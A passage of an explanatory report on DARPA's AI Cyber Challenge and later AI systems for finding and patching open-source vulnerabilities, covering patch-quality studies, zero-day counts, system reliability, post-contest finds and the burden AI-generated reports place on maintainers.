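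These errors are damaging, but they made the patches look better than they were, so they give no reason to think the true share of clean fixes was above 26%. flyingpenguin's stronger point is that the study has no human baseline, and the kernel maintainers' faulty first fix shows why one matters. 1Password also concedes that its limits on cost and tool settings may have reduced the models' performance. The 26% is best read as a result for hard flaws under difficult conditions, including misleading instructions, not as a general rate for AI patches.

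*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), an independent university study, supports the finding that models tend to block the attack they are shown and miss similar ones. The study used 101 publicly known flaws in C, C++ and Java. One AI agent wrote an attack, a second patched the program, and the first then looked for another way to exploit the same flaw. It found one in 41% of the runs, after the patch had stopped the original attack.

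The researchers then tested the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. The official fixes stopped all of these attacks. Patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass blocked 78.1% of them, and repeated attacks and repairs raised this to 84.7%. That is far above 1Password's 26%, but it is the share of attacks blocked, so a patch that stops four attacks out of five gets credit for those four, whereas 1Password would count it as a failure. The flaws in *P2Patch* were also older, so the models may have known some of the fixes.

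Iranmanesh and colleagues provide some of the comparison with human patches that 1Password lacks. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let an archive write files outside its target folder. Their fix checked whether the new file's path began with the folder's path, so if the folder was called "target", a path into a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" would pass. The maintainers closed this gap only in 2025. The researchers found 14 gaps in official fixes that maintainers later closed, in one case after nine and a half years. Human patches fail in the same way as AI ones, so an official fix is an imperfect standard for judging an AI patch.

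Two other studies from 2026 also found high failure rates, though on different kinds of flaws. *Why LLMs Fail* examined 319 AI patches for 64 Java flaws and found that 51.4% of the patches took a fundamentally wrong approach. The patches were much better at keeping the program working than at removing the flaw. Infinite loops were among the easier flaws to fix in that study, with 45% fixed, but were among the hardest in AIxCC. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* examined flaws in applications built on LLMs and found that an average of 72.3% of patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both.

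Newer systems do well on the software flaws used in AIxCC. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the final, and Zhang and colleagues call the performance striking. *Prism* (2026), a system from the Korean university KAIST, fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws, or 84%. It did worse on the 21 flaws where the crash report did not mention the code that needed fixing, repairing 13 of them, or 62%. But Claude Code, using a model from early 2025, also appeared to fix 84% of the final's flaws when only automatic checks counted, so a rate like this means little unless people have reviewed the patches. DARPA has also been publishing the challenges since the final, and newer models may have been trained on them.

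## Whether the systems work on real projects, and who checks what they find

In the final, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, which are a better test of the systems than the planted ones. Published counts of these zero-days range from 18 to 27.

### The zero-days of the final

In August 2025 Carney announced that the systems had found 18 zero-days, 6 in C and 12 in Java. They had written patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Both counts include any patch a system produced during the contest, whether or not the project adopted it. According to Woeste, Ada Logics, a security firm that OSTIF brought in to check the findings, reproduced 27.

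None of the three accounts explains the differences, but the counts seem to come from different stages. According to Carney's slides, disclosure to the projects was still under way. Zhang and colleagues had the full database and counted distinct flaws. Woeste's 27 are candidate issues, some of which turned out not to be security problems.

The label "zero-day" is also imprecise. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of Woeste's 27, though the project had not fixed it. Carney's slides mark one C flaw, in systemd, as a "replay", apparently the organisers' word for an old flaw put back into the code. Conversely, a few of the 63 flaws counted as planted were real. AIxCC's notes on Apache POI describe one that the challenge's author found by looking for a mistake known from two other Apache libraries. It lets a malicious document write files outside the intended folder. Several teams detected flaws in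 POI, but Zhang and colleagues report that none patched any of the POI flaws on the scored list.

Most of the zero-days look less serious than that. Of the ten C flaws that Zhang and colleagues list, four are signed integer overflows, in which a calculation gives a number too large for its type. Three are other crashes, and one is a memory leak. The remaining two, in curl and Wireshark, are buffer overflows, which are the most likely of the ten to be dangerous. At least ten of the 15 Java flaws exhaust the program's memory or its stack, the space it uses to keep track of nested function calls. An attacker could use one of these Java flaws to crash a server that processes uploaded documents, but not normally to steal data or take control.

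The POI project warns users to expect any exception, so some or all of the four zero-days found there may not count as vulnerabilities. Woeste's list of six affected projects omits POI, PDFBox, systemd and Wireshark, which together account for 15 of the 25 flaws in the later count. If the six are the projects where a finding mattered for security, only about ten of the zero-days mattered, but Woeste does not say how she chose the projects.

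Some projects had fixed their flaws before Ada Logics could report them. Woeste thinks this happened because the teams had already given those projects the contest's harnesses, which then found the same bugs. This was useful to the projects, but it makes these finds weaker evidence for AI, because ordinary fuzzing was probably enough to find the bugs once someone had written a harness.

### Breakdowns and cloud dependence

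Anyone who wanted to use the systems after the contest first had to get them running. The systems were unreliable even in the final, where those placed second and third stopped producing output partway through. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single planted flaw, ran out of computing resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for PoVs but earned only 14.2 points for patches, because the code that submitted them had a bug. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that used only basic techniques, but applied them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

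Some of the failures came from quirks that users would also encounter outside the contest. PDFBox downloads its own copy of a fuzzing tool, which bypassed the versions the teams had installed. One systemd flaw crashes the program only on the second run of an input, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid proofs. Outside the contest, though, an operator could restart a stalled system or correct its settings, which the rules of the final did not allow.

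A bigger problem with the released code was that it depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found this dependence in all seven systems. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage, and it called Microsoft's cloud service to add or remove machines as it ran. The systems also had no internal connections that would let a researcher combine, say, one team's fuzzer with another's patcher. Every team had built its own software for tracking LLM spending. Tracking matters because a run without limits can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

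Chin and colleagues' comparison shows that Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain later released versions of their systems that run on a single machine, and that Shellphish published instructions for doing so. Their description of the systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams" is therefore too strong for these four. It fits the other three better, including the winner.

Their remedy, also called OSS-CRS, is a common framework that runs such systems on one computer and limits how much each can spend. Moving Team Atlanta's three bug finders into it took about one, three and more than four person-days, respectively. The researchers replaced the cloud machinery and dropped some secondary parts, including one that had contributed only 1.7% of the system's results in the contest, but left the main bug-finding methods almost unchanged. The dependence on the cloud therefore came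 mostly from how the bug finders were packaged. The framework still requires a project in OSS-Fuzz format with at least one harness.

### Finds after the contest

Chin and colleagues then ran the bug finders on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, ranging from 3,000 to almost 2 million lines of code. Each project got 24 hours, 16 processor cores and $50 of LLM credit. The systems found ten new bugs, three of them high-severity. By publication, the maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet replied to the other six reports.

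This is the best evidence that the contest methods carry over to real projects, because the set-up is known and modest. One of the models was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the result does not depend wholly on the latest AI. But the researchers belong to the group that built the system, and they report no comparison with plain fuzzing on the same projects. They also reviewed every patch by hand before sending it.

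Woeste reports larger totals from three finalists:

| Team | Flaws reported | Projects | Confirmed or fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Team Atlanta's 25 probably include the first ten. Maintainers had confirmed or fixed a little over two-thirds of the top two teams' reports. This is a much better record than the zero-days in the final had, and the reports cover widely used software such as PHP, the directory server OpenLDAP and the boot loader U-Boot. Twelve of 42-b3yond-6ug's finds were in or around the Linux kernel, which the organisers had dropped from the final.

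The flaws in the totals vary widely in importance. FuzzingBrain's list for CUPS, the printing system used on Linux and macOS, includes a buffer overflow and a flaw in the login process. Two other entries have names that begin with "fuzz", which suggests they are mistakes in the test harnesses rather than in CUPS itself.

DARPA paid for some of this work. It set aside $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed flaws in important software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. These figures overlap with Woeste's, so the two cannot be added together.

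It is hard to tell how much of the later success is due to the contest systems and how much to newer models. Woeste does not name the models used. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in a separate campaign covering 70 codebases, with 1,357 confirmed and 466 fixes merged. Those numbers are far larger than any from AIxCC, but the company does not attribute them to Buttercup, its contest system. Some of its finds also fall outside what the final tested, such as a bug that lets go-jose, a Go library that checks digital signatures, accept a forged signature.

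### Critical infrastructure

DARPA wanted the technology to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services, but they have been slow to adopt it. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Some operators did not see how the tools would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Theori now sells its system, Xint, to businesses.

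The main success that Cybersecurity Dive reports is a project in which Trail of Bits and the US health department look for flaws in medical devices. But Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for it, because the contest systems read source code and the programs inside such devices usually come as binary code, the form a processor runs. The finalists also had to make their systems write reports for people, since only a scoring program read their reports in the contest.

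Operators gain indirectly when the teams fix open-source components that equipment makers use. They can also benefit through Microsoft, where Taesoo Kim and several other members of Team Atlanta now work. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of cooperating AI agents built around lessons from the contest. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, reported that selected US agencies and their partners could try it. The contest influences such users more through people and ideas than through the seven released systems.

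### The work AIxCC made for maintainers

AIxCC itself seems to have burdened maintainers very little. Over several rounds of testing, Ada Logics reproduced each bug before reporting it, and in several cases it sent a patch written by one of the systems. Woeste says the aim was to distinguish these reports from the poor ones maintainers were already receiving. OSTIF also asked the projects about their experience, but her account quotes none of the answers.

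Handling 27 issues this carefully took many people, from Ada Logics, OSTIF, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Kudu Dynamics and all seven teams. The disclosure shows that AI findings need not be a nuisance if somebody pays experts to check them first, but it leaves open whether the systems can do without those experts.

Daniel Stenberg of curl has given the fullest public account by a maintainer of an AIxCC project, though most of it concerns reports unrelated to the contest. In his blog post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that colleagues on the security team might have only three hours a week for curl, and that eight worthless reports had arrived in the previous week. The project closed its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, in January 2026. Stenberg explains in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that by then fewer than one report in twenty was real.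 Many described functions that did not exist, or objected to any use of a common C function that can be unsafe.

A PoV requirement would have stopped nearly all of these, because an invented function cannot crash a program. The contest's design was ahead of most projects' practice on this point.

The main problem then shifted from the quality of reports to their number. Stenberg told CyberScoop that poor reports had fallen sharply since March 2026 as the models improved, while the total kept growing. On daniel.haxx.se, he writes that curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes the same shift elsewhere. The security inbox of the encryption library OpenSSL went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, who founded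 Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. At the end of November, *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) described record numbers of private reports on the code-hosting site.

### Do a crash and a patch solve the problem?

Chin and colleagues argue that systems like those in AIxCC supply the patches maintainers lack. They cite the video software FFmpeg, whose maintainers accused Google of "CVE slop" for reporting valid bugs without fixes. Roberts quotes the project's complaint that "AI generated bug reports without patches are a new challenge" for volunteers. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise says, in its advice to people who use AI to find flaws, that patches and proof matter more than ever.

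The opposing view is that even a good report takes human time. *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions*, a developer's account on frenck.dev, points out that someone must still triage the report, discuss it, release the fix and warn users. A PoV does not show whether others have reported the same flaw, which was Torvalds's complaint, or whether the project regards the crash as a security matter. Someone must also review the patch, since many AI patches that pass automatic checks are wrong.

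A scan of curl in May 2026 shows how much maintainers still have to judge what AI tools report. Anthropic's Mythos, then among the strongest models for finding vulnerabilities, reported five. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, Stenberg's team spent a few hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, much like the exceptions in POI.

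The teams building the newer tools are trying to automate this judgment too. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim says developers often answer a report by saying the program is behaving as documented. MDASH therefore has one agent argue the developer's side and another argue that the finding has security implications. If they disagree, the system treats the finding as less certain and spends more effort checking it. Woeste recommended a similar approach after the contest.

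### GitHub's pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, ran one such system, MDASH, on six open-source projects to test how far it could go before people had to step in. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that MDASH produced thousands of raw findings, which the companies reduced to 99 checked, private reports.

According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, GitHub's security team removed duplicates after the AI scan. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and released 14 of the fixes. The article does not give the number of reports that maintainers rejected. Four of the six projects, including the web framework Express, are written mainly in languages that the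 AIxCC final left out.

Maintainers of the image-processing software ImageMagick said that they used to need 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes made them much more efficient. The maintainers of Netty, a Java networking library, said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them, which depended on the little time maintainers had.

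Manual checking took about two days per project, or 12 days for all six. With eight-hour days, that is about one hour of work per report if one researcher worked at a time, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked together. People still had to check the reports, but the pilot moved much of that work from volunteers to paid specialists, as OSTIF had done for AIxCC. The maintainers still had to review and release the fixes.

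This arrangement helps the projects that get it, but critics question whether it can keep up. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports, citing Anthropic, that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of the model's more than 23,000 candidate vulnerabilities, or about 8%, and confirmed 1,726 of them. Since about nine in ten of the reviewed findings were real, better filtering would not shrink the backlog much.

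More paid help is coming. Poireault lists five industry initiatives launched between May and July 2026 to fix open-source flaws faster, and in July the US government announced a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. But the shortage of people who can repair code extends beyond volunteer projects. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had been in touch because AI models were finding vulnerabilities the banks were not equipped to fix.
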